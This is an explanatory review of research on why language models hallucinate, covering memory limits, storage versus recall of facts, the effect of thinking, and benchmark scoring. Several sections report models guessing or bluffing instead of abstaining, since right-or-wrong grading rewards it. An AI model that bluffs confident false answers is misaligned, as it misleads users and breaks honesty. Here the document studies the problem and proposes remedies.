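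Copied errors probably follow a different pattern from invented ones, because repetition in the training text makes a model less likely to invent a birthday but more likely to learn a popular myth. Removing false statements from that text would get rid of the myth, but the model still wouldn't know a birthday that nobody wrote down. Post-training already reduces some copied errors, including misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

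### Why limited memory leads to confident errors

The singleton theorem is about facts that are missing from the training text. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, proved that a model with limited memory would still make confident errors even if it tried to avoid them by treating everything outside the text as false and declining to assert it. Under this policy, the model would only need to recognize a finite list of facts.

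They treat the model as a device that receives a claim and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the claim is to be on the list. The facts are random, so the device cannot compress them by finding a pattern, and they are a tiny fraction of all plausible claims. Training penalizes low scores for facts and high scores for false claims, using the same logarithmic penalty as cross-entropy. One might expect a device that is short of memory to forget some facts, or to give doubtful claims a score in the middle. Guo and Li showed that neither is the best use of its memory. The best device gives every fact the same high score, gives most false claims a score of zero, and gives a fraction *q** of false claims exactly the same high score as the facts. The memory it needs for each fact is

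log₂(1/*q**) bits

so with *b* bits per fact, *q** is 1/2^*b*. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

The Bloom filter, an older data structure, saves space on a similar principle. Suppose a program stored a 10-bit fingerprint of each fact instead of the fact itself. Every true fact would match its own fingerprint, but a false claim would sometimes match one by coincidence. At 10 bits per fact, the optimal device gives about one false claim in 1,024 the same score as a fact. There are 10 trillion possible 13-digit numbers, so if 10,000 of them were stored as facts, nearly 10 billion others would look just as genuine.

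A stricter cutoff cannot separate these false claims from the facts, because their scores are identical. Guo and Li also studied systems that simply accept or reject claims and have a fixed amount of memory per fact. They proved that, as the number of possible claims grows without limit, such a system cannot reduce its false acceptances to zero unless it also rejects nearly every true fact. This holds whether or not the system uses its memory well.

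The result is called a rate-distortion theorem, a term from the study of compression, where rate is the amount of storage and distortion is the amount of error. To test it, Guo and Li trained very small networks to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters. As the theorem predicts, the networks gave some false strings scores as high as those of the true ones. They used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. Guo and Li then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on 10,000 random numbers or real book identifiers. It came within 14 to 22% of the minimum.

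In these tests, a model judges claims, which is a different task from answering an open-ended question. The facts involved also have no pattern. However, the theorem explains why a shortage of memory can produce confident errors instead of blanks, which "the model ran out of space" does not explain.

### How much a parameter can hold

Whether memory runs short depends on how many bits of fact each parameter holds. Researchers estimate this by training models on invented facts and measuring how many they retain. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) review this work in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*. They report that Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per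 parameter with random data.

Facts differ in how much information they contain. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the founding year of an institution at about 9 bits, because it could be any of roughly 500 years. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) calculates that an invented biography of the kind used in these experiments contains about 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

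At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters could hold 20 billion bits, enough for about 420 million such biographies. At 1 bit per parameter, it could hold 210 million. These are upper limits, because most rare facts do not appear 100 times in the training text, and language and reasoning also take up capacity in the same parameters. If only 1% of the 20 billion bits went to 40 million obscure facts, each would get 5 bits. Under Guo and Li's theorem, one false claim in 32 would then look like a fact.

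The available memory can fall far below the ceiling. In their Qwen experiment, fine-tuning changed only a small set of added parameters, and each stored about 0.17 to 0.27 bits, roughly a tenth of the usual estimate.

Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier experiments understate capacity because researchers trained the networks too briefly and tuned their settings too little. In their tests, with up to 49,920 facts and up to 40,000 repetitions of each, the number of facts a network could memorize grew exponentially with its width. But their count of the necessary parameters leaves out the table that represents each name and answer, which grew with the number of facts. Also, no developer repeats an obscure fact thousands of times in pretraining, so the result is better evidence of what a network could store than of what it stores after pretraining.

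Evidence from released models suggests that size limits factual knowledge. Li tested 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions of increasing obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones were not detectably more accurate than older ones of the same size, even though small models have become much better at reasoning. Larger models usually also learn from more text, so the link between size and accuracy doesn't show how much of the gain comes from a greater capacity to store facts.

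### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers claim that no language model can be free of hallucination. The best-known argument, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) by Xu and colleagues, uses diagonalization, a method that constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Here the list contains the successive versions of a model as its training continues. The proof pairs each version with a different question and defines the "correct" answer as something other than what that version says, so every version is wrong about at least one question. Xu and colleagues proved that for any computable model, meaning any that a computer can run, there is a computable set of correct answers on which all its versions fail in this way.

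The theorem is sound, but it does little to explain why models get facts such as birthdays wrong. The proof defines the correct answers solely to contradict the model, and nothing suggests that real facts follow that pattern. The theorem also doesn't show how often a model will err. Karpowicz's *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives another impossibility proof and describes one by Banerjee and colleagues that draws on Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Turing's work on problems that no program can solve.

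Kalai and colleagues reject the general claim that hallucinations are inevitable. In OpenAI's summary, they explain that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. For example, someone could easily build a system that never hallucinates by having it look up a fixed set of questions in a database, do arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise say "I don't know". Their bound would not constrain this system because it would be badly calibrated in their sense, meaning that it would not reproduce the range of text that people write. The bound applies to base models that pretraining has made calibrated. A post-trained model may depart from calibration, and Kalai and colleagues think a well-aligned one should.

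Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied Kalai and Vempala's earlier setting and found that errors are unavoidable there when a model innovates, meaning that it generates statements that were not in the training text. Such a model will hallucinate with high probability whether or not it is calibrated, and more training text alone does not remove the problem. This result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it does not cover conclusions that a model can reach by reasoning. For arbitrary facts, though, it implies that a model can safely do only two things, repeat what it has learned or decline to answer.

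Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asked how many questions a system can answer without error if it may decline the rest. Imamura showed that in some areas of mathematics, no program can answer every question that has a settled answer without making a mistake. One example is whether a statement can be proved or disproved from a fixed set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic. The program must either decline some of the statements that the axioms settle or get some wrong. As Imamura acknowledges, this result concerns the worst case and does not estimate how often real models hallucinate.

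Birthdays don't pose this difficulty, because a program can look them up in a finite list. A model answering from memory can't do this reliably because, as Guo and Li describe, it has only a compressed version of the list. It can abstain more often to avoid false answers, but it will then also decline some questions that it would have answered correctly. How often post-trained models abstain depends on what their later training rewards, and much of that training rewards guessing.

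## Is a missing fact absent from the model, or stored but not recalled?

A model that gives a false answer may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it. A model that lacks a fact needs more training text or more parameters, while a model that cannot recall one may need only a better prompt, time to think, or different post-training. Accuracy scores don't distinguish between these failures, because both produce wrong answers.

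In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI and concluded that the best of them had stored nearly all the facts in the test. Most of these models' errors were failures of recall. The conclusion is well supported for facts in English Wikipedia, but obscure facts may often be missing from the models.

### How the test separates storage from recall

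The rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to the question "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" To find out why, Calderon and colleagues check whether the model can reproduce the fact in its original context. In one task, the model continues the Wikipedia passage about Oasis, cut off just before the name of the club. In the other, a question about the club replaces the unfinished sentence. They count the fact as encoded if the model is right in more than half of its graded answers to at least one task. The model has to answer without reasoning first, since it might otherwise infer the club from other facts about the band.

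Knowing a fact is a stricter standard. The model must answer four questions about the fact without a passage. Two direct questions ask for the item that comes later in the Wikipedia text (where did Oasis play its first gig?), and two reverse questions ask for the item that comes earlier (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). One question in each pair stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is more conversational. The model counts as knowing the fact only if more than half of its graded answers to each of the four questions are correct.

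The full test, called WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each. The ten are the two encoding tasks and the four questions above, plus a multiple-choice version of each of those four. An automated pipeline built on Gemini 2.5 Pro searched a sample of 10,000 Wikipedia pages for facts that were hard to guess and would not change. It then wrote the questions and used web searches to discard any with more than one possible answer. Each model answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, which produced more than 4 million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them, and a grader built on GPT-5 agreed with its grades on 98.2% of a sample.

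Each fact then falls into one of five profiles. The table explains them with the Oasis example and gives the share of facts in each profile for three of the models.

| Profile | What the model can do with the Oasis fact | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Cannot complete the passage, and cannot answer all four questions even with thinking | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
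| Recall failure | Completes the passage, but cannot answer all four questions even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Direct recall | Completes the passage and answers all four questions without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Completes the passage, but needs thinking to answer all four questions | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Inference without encoding | Cannot complete the passage, but answers all four questions with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

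Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these figures fell to 11% and 12%. Recall failures therefore made up about 87% of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro did not know and 75% of those that GPT-5 did not know. GPT-5.2, a later model, did somewhat worse than GPT-5, with 92% of facts encoded and 18% encoded but not recalled.

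Calderon and colleagues also compared four sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model. The larger versions stored more facts and recalled a larger share of what they had stored. Encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the version with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the version with 27 billion. Among encoded facts, the share recalled without thinking rose from about 6% in the smallest version to 24%, 37% and 47% in the successively larger ones. Recall failures also rose, from 13% of all facts in the smallest version to 32% in the largest, and the researchers conclude that making a model larger does not necessarily improve its recall. But that rise may reflect the greater number of encoded facts, since a model can only fail to recall what it has encoded, and the smallest version had encoded very little.

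### Rare facts and reversed questions

Earlier studies found that models do badly on rarely mentioned subjects and usually attributed this to limited capacity. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a difference of 5 points. Among the encoded facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but only 63.3% of the rare ones, a difference of 21 points. The other leading models showed the same pattern. In small models such as Gemma 3 4B, rare facts were also much less likely to be encoded than popular ones.

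The gap between rare and popular facts was smaller for encoding (5 points) than for recall (21 points), partly because a model that has encoded nearly every fact has little room for a large encoding gap. Rarity increased the rate of encoding failures by a larger factor. Gemini 3 Pro was 11 times as likely to have failed to encode a rare fact as a popular one (5.5% against 0.5%), and about 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall one it had encoded. But encoding failures were so uncommon that most of its errors on rare facts still came from recall.

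The order in which a question presents a fact also matters. A model trained on "A is B" tends to fail when a question gives B and asks for A, a problem called the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated it in *The Reversal Curse* with facts about invented celebrities. In one example described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a training sentence presented Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". Given that description, the model was no more likely to produce her name than a random name.

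A likely reason is that pretraining teaches a model to predict what comes next. Seeing a name followed by a film title trains it to produce the film from the name, but not the name from the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) offers some support. GLM, which learns to fill gaps using the text on both sides, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama, which only predicts the next token, scored zero. More training text alone does not solve the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to Zipf's law, by which a few things come up very often and most come up rarely, so a rare fact may appear in only one order however large the collection is. They proposed training on every text twice, forwards and then backwards, while leaving names intact.

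The reversal curse still makes current models less accurate, but they no longer fail completely on reverse questions. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions about encoded facts and 74% of reverse questions. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. This penalty disappeared with multiple-choice questions. Reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one of them.

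The multiple-choice result shows that the model stores the fact, but not that it stores the association in both directions. A multiple-choice question includes the answer, so if Oasis is one of the four bands listed, a model can take each band in turn and check whether the Boardwalk follows, which is the order it learned from Wikipedia. It could therefore pass with the association stored in only that direction.

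Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of rewording in 104 comparisons between Wikipedia-like and conversational questions, so the failures seem to depend more on what information a question supplies and what it asks for than on its exact phrasing.

### Correct answers that a model never gives

Researchers can also look for stored facts inside the network. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on who people married, which companies made products, which labels musicians recorded for and who wrote particular books. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. They then trained a simple classifier, on a separate set of questions, to use the model's internal numbers to predict whether an answer is correct.

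To compare the classifier with the model's own output, they defined knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" about 1% and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked three of them correctly, for a score of 3/8. The classifier ranked both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, for a score of 8/8.

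Averaged over the three models, the classifier scored 40% higher than the best method based on the models' output probabilities. One such method was to ask the model whether an answer was true and measure the probability that it would say yes. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

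Ranking given answers is easier than producing one, as with multiple choice, and a classifier trained on 2,000 similar questions might learn general signs of a plausible spouse or record label. Still, using the classifier to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and accuracy would have reached 32% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. So a model's failure to produce a fact, even over many attempts, is weak evidence that the fact is absent. However, *Inside-Out* tested only small models released in 2024 because of the cost of testing larger ones.

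### Why thinking helps with simple questions

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had found to be encoded but not directly recalled. Why it helps is less obvious here than in mathematics, because a question such as where Oasis first played has no steps to work through. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, reducing the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

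Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. The first is that thinking might make a model's answers more varied, so that one of eight is more likely to be right by luck. But in the models trained to think, correct answers also became more consistent, which greater variety cannot explain. In Gemma 3, which was only prompted to write out intermediate steps, the answers became less consistent. The second is that the model infers the answer from related facts, such as that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. The researchers favor the third, that thinking helps the model find a fact it has already stored. They point out that thinking recovered at most 20% of the facts that had failed the encoding test. This is suggestive, but facts that fail the test are probably also more obscure, which could make them harder to infer as well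 as harder to recall.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examines how thinking aids recall in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, models in which users can switch thinking on or off. The tests used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates. With up to 100 answers sampled per question, thinking made it more likely that at least one was correct, and in some cases nearly doubled that chance. Thinking helped no more on questions labeled as needing several steps than on simple ones, though only 97 questions were labeled as needing several steps.

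Part of the benefit of thinking came from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 0.206 to 0.262, and on EntityQuestions from 0.457 to 0.554. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the improvement did not come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. Every extra token gives the network another round of computation before it answers, and later tokens can draw on the results of earlier ones. On SimpleQA Verified, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

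In one example, the model was asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. Without thinking, it answered 2019. With thinking, it correctly answered 2018, although in its thinking it only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. It also answered 2018 when the thinking was replaced with filler of the same length, but not when it was replaced with a single "Let me think."

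The content of the thinking matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as a list with thinking switched off. The list helped considerably more than filler of similar length and recovered most of the improvement that thinking had brought over repeated attempts. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but when thinking, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. With thinking switched off, it still answered correctly when given the list without the tenth king, but named the seventh king when given filler of the same length. The researchers call this factual priming, after the way one idea brings related ideas to mind in people.

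The related facts a model recalls while thinking come from the same unreliable memory as the answer. *Thinking to Recall* used a model with web search to check every fact in the thinking. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were correct when all the facts were true, against 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce more errors in both the thinking and the answer, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The difference remained but was much smaller. This does not prove that a false fact in the thinking causes a wrong answer, since something else about an attempt may produce both. But keeping only the attempts whose facts were all true raised expected accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%.

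### When thinking produces more false answers

A model that thinks can recall more and still make more false statements, because it may also attempt questions that it would otherwise have declined. In April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reported such a case. The company tested three models that think before answering on PersonQA, a set of questions about public facts concerning people. The older o1 answered 47% correctly and 16% wrongly. The newer o3 answered 59% correctly but 33% wrongly, and the smaller o4-mini answered 36% correctly and 48% wrongly. (OpenAI does not define the denominator of its "hallucination rate", but the figures fit a share of all questions.)

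On that reading, o1 left 37% of the questions without a right or wrong answer, and o3 left only 8%. OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both true and false, and said more research was needed to establish why. It attributed o4-mini's result to smaller models storing less knowledge. All three models think, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking, and o3 also differed from o1 in its training.

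Comparing one model at different levels of thinking avoids this problem. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) compared 14 models this way on SimpleQA and two other question sets, with most of the models told to answer only when sure. More thinking did not consistently improve accuracy. The share of all SimpleQA questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model.

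Most of the new errors came from questions that the model had previously declined to answer. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95% of the new wrong answers replaced abstentions. By contrast, Grok 3 mini gave fewer wrong answers when it thought more, and 93% of the wrong answers that disappeared were replaced by abstentions rather than correct answers.

In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked about an honor from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. With little thinking, it abstained. With more, it first suggested "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details and became fairly confident in 2005, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues liken this to confirmation bias, the human habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. They also found that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 17% of the way through long thinking, compared with 46% for short thinking. But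 the long thinking was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer appeared after more text.

Zhao and colleagues add a theoretical limit. If a model answers from memory, its thinking comes from the same parameters as its answer, so thinking can bring out information about the correct answer but cannot create any. Suppose a question has *m* equally likely answers and the trained model holds *I* bits of information about which is correct. Then, however long the model thinks,

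probability of not answering correctly ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1)/log₂ *m*

For a birthday that appeared nowhere in the training text, *I* is 0 and *m* is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time. The bound is loose, since blind guessing would fail 99.7% of the time. If the model has stored the birthday, *I* is about 8.5 bits and the theorem sets no minimum failure rate. The theorem is therefore compatible with the finding that thinking recovers encoded facts. It also doesn't determine how many false answers a model gives, because it counts abstentions as failures.

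Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with and without search on questions that require hard-to-find information. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41% to 53% and lowered the share of questions the model answered wrongly from 17% to 8%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much thinking left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested gpt-oss-120B at three levels of reasoning effort on obscure facts about Arab culture. The table shows its answers to the questions in Arabic as a share of all questions.

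| Effort | Average thinking tokens | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 17.9% | 80.8% | 1.3% |
| Medium | 370 | 21.6% | 75.9% | 2.5% |
| High | 1,499 | 23.8% | 73.6% | 2.6% |

Here more thinking reduced false answers, but going from low to high effort took 18 times as many tokens and gained only 6 correct answers per hundred questions. The high-effort result is somewhat inflated, because in nearly half of the samples the model reached its length limit before it finished thinking, and the comparison left out questions without enough usable answers.

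The difference from Zhao and colleagues' results is probably due to abstention. At low effort, gpt-oss-120B declined to answer only about 1 question in 100, so there were almost no abstentions for extra thinking to turn into guesses. Extra thinking can do much more harm in a model that often abstains.

Other 2026 tests also give reason to doubt any general rule about the effect of thinking. *HalluHard* (2026) found that its effect on abstention depends on the model. On questions about invented subjects, *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models trained to think made up more answers than other models, but that more thinking did not increase the rate. Claude Fable 5.2's results on AA-Omniscience also varied little between thinking settings. For recall, having thinking on at all seems to matter more than the amount of thinking, and Zhao and colleagues likewise note that turning it on can help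 even when adding more does not.

### How far the recall explanation goes

The figures from WikiProfile depend heavily on how the test defines "encoded" and "known". A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. These rules would produce a gap between encoded and known facts even if every task were equally hard. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would pass at least one encoding task for 99% of facts and all four questions for only 66%. Results on questions about the same fact are not independent, so the real distortion is smaller but still substantial.

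The strict rule considerably raises GPT-5's failure rate. Without thinking, the model failed the four-question test on about 35% of its encoded facts, but failed the two direct questions on only 17%. With thinking, the figures fall to about 13% and 5%. The risk of a recall failure on a direct question, such as where Oasis first played, is therefore lower than the headline figure. Still, 17% is several times the 5% of facts that GPT-5 had not encoded, so the main conclusion holds for questions asked without thinking. With thinking, encoding failures and recall failures on direct questions are about equally common.

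A harder problem is that the encoding test supplies strong clues. The passages average 116 words, and one about the Scottish band Love and Money names the singer, drummer and keyboard player before the model has to name the bassist. The pipeline was meant to exclude answers that a reader could guess, and the smallest Gemma model completed only 14% of the facts, so the passages do not make most answers obvious. But larger models are better at guessing from context. Testing them on passages about events after their training ended would show how many of their correct completions are guesses.

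Even when a model isn't guessing, the passage may supply related facts that make the answer easier to produce, as the list of kings did in the Nepal example. A fact then counts as "encoded" if the model can recover it with a great deal of help, and a weakly stored fact could meet that standard. If so, "stored" and "absent" are the ends of a range, and more training on a fact might improve recall by storing it more firmly. The distinction between missing knowledge and poor recall would then be less useful for choosing a remedy than it seems.

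The choice of facts also limits the conclusion. Developers very likely train on English Wikipedia, often more than once, so even the facts on WikiProfile's least-viewed pages are well documented compared with most of what people might ask about. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to other material.

Aijaz and colleagues got very different results for 791,060 facts about Arab culture taken from Arabic Wikipedia. They asked five open-weight models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English, and called a fact unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were correct. Depending on the model and language, 67 to 93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the most-viewed tenth, at least 58% were unknown for each model. The grader sometimes rejected correct answers, so the true figures are probably a little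 lower.

Aijaz and colleagues take these facts to be missing from the models, mainly because the models never answered 91 to 98% of the unknown ones correctly in eight attempts. That is not enough evidence, because *Inside-Out* found that some answers that did not appear in 1,000 attempts still ranked first inside the model. Aijaz and colleagues also note that models from different developers lack largely the same facts, as they would if the facts were scarce in everyone's training text. But models also find scarce facts hardest to recall, so this pattern fits both explanations. The researchers concede that the practical result is the same whether a fact is missing or impossible to extract.

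The small gains from thinking are somewhat better evidence that many of the facts are missing. Thinking raised the share of facts that Gemma 4 12B knew from 6.5% to 9% in Arabic and from 10% to 11.7% in English. If most of the unknown facts had been encoded, thinking should have recovered more, since it recovered about a fifth of the encoded but unrecalled facts even in Gemma 3 27B, which had no special training for it. Models also used more thinking tokens on facts they did not know. gpt-oss-120B averaged 412 tokens on unknown Arabic facts and 210 on known ones, and about 99% of the tokens used on unknown facts led to wrong answers.

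Missing knowledge would also fit Li's evidence that a model's size limits how many obscure facts it can learn. But the Arabic test and Calderon and colleagues' study used different models as well as different facts. Calderon and colleagues' strongest results come from large commercial models, while the Arabic test covered only open-weight ones, and smaller Gemma models related to these had also failed to encode many English facts. Having both groups of models complete the original Arabic passages would show how much of the difference comes from the facts and how much from the models.

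## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

A model that lacks a fact, or cannot recall it, can avoid a false answer by abstaining. Post-training could teach it to do this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers judge models mostly by tests on which guessing scores better than abstaining. The arithmetic behind this argument is hard to dispute, but how much guessing the argument explains is less clear, because they don't measure how strongly test scores shape training. Training a model on facts it has not already learned can also lead to false answers, mainly by damaging its memory of other facts.

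### How ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, so "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses and no chance if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Abstaining always scores zero, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right and so has an expected score above zero. The same holds for a model with a search engine when its search doesn't settle the question.

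If two models know the same facts and only one of them guesses when unsure, the one that guesses will get the higher score on a test that treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues compare this model to a student who bluffs in an exam. People learn outside school that bluffing can have bad consequences, but developers evaluate models mainly with tests of this kind.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, and SWE-bench, where a model's software repair either passes the tests or fails. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates responses from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still get a lower rating than a fair response that contains a hallucination.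 Four of the ten benchmarks use a language model as a grader, which may occasionally accept a bluff as correct and so reward bluffing slightly more.

In OpenAI's own results on SimpleQA, o4-mini ranks above the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini by accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. According to figures reproduced in MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI's New Research Blames Industry Benchmarks for AI Hallucinations*, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage correct gives −51 for o4-mini and −4 for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

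Kalai and colleagues don't expect better models to eliminate the problem, because some real questions are unanswerable no matter how much a model knows, searches or reasons.

### Stating the cost of a wrong answer

Their remedy is to add a confidence target, *t*, to the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has probability *c* of being right, its average score is

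*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*, so a model gets the highest expected score by following the instruction. The table shows the expected score at different targets for an answer with a 60% chance of being right. Abstaining scores 0 in every row.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of the 60% answer |
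|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 (net score) | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

(The September 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.)

Some exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Hallucination researchers have also used penalties, but usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt, and doing this in mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench instead of adding more specialist hallucination tests.

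If a test does not state its penalty for wrong answers, developers have to choose between a cautious model and a bold one. Each does better under some penalties, and developers can disagree about which penalty is fair. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can do best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioral calibration. An evaluator can check it by comparing the numbers of right and wrong answers at several penalty levels, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

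*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, tests the idea on SimpleQA. The researchers gave four models a safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell in the table below gives the score per 100 questions, first without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Net score, no rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
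|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

The safeguard improved every model's net score but reduced every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt told the models to guess if unsure, the safeguard improved accuracy too, by 1 or 2 points. But with that prompt, the safeguard chose the better of two answers and never abstained, so the gain does not show that abstaining no longer reduced accuracy.

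Even without the safeguard, stating the rule raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22, which suggests that both models could hold back some of their worst guesses but did not do so by default. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, had an accuracy that rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess, so it had been declining some questions that it could get right.

The models abstained far too rarely when the penalty for wrong answers was higher. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that they abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but that without the safeguard all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

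### Objections to the incentive argument

Russ Abbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, argues that scoring is not the root cause. Developers train language models to produce fluent language, and nothing in that training teaches a model to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Abbott compares this to expecting a 3D printer to judge whether the objects it makes are fit for their purpose. As an account of pretraining, this is close to what Kalai and colleagues say themselves. Their claim about scoring concerns a later stage, and is meant to explain why false answers survive post-training. The SimpleQA results also count against Abbott's stronger conclusion, because a model with no ability to judge its answers could not have improved its net score by choosing which questions to decline. (How good that ability is remains a separate question.)

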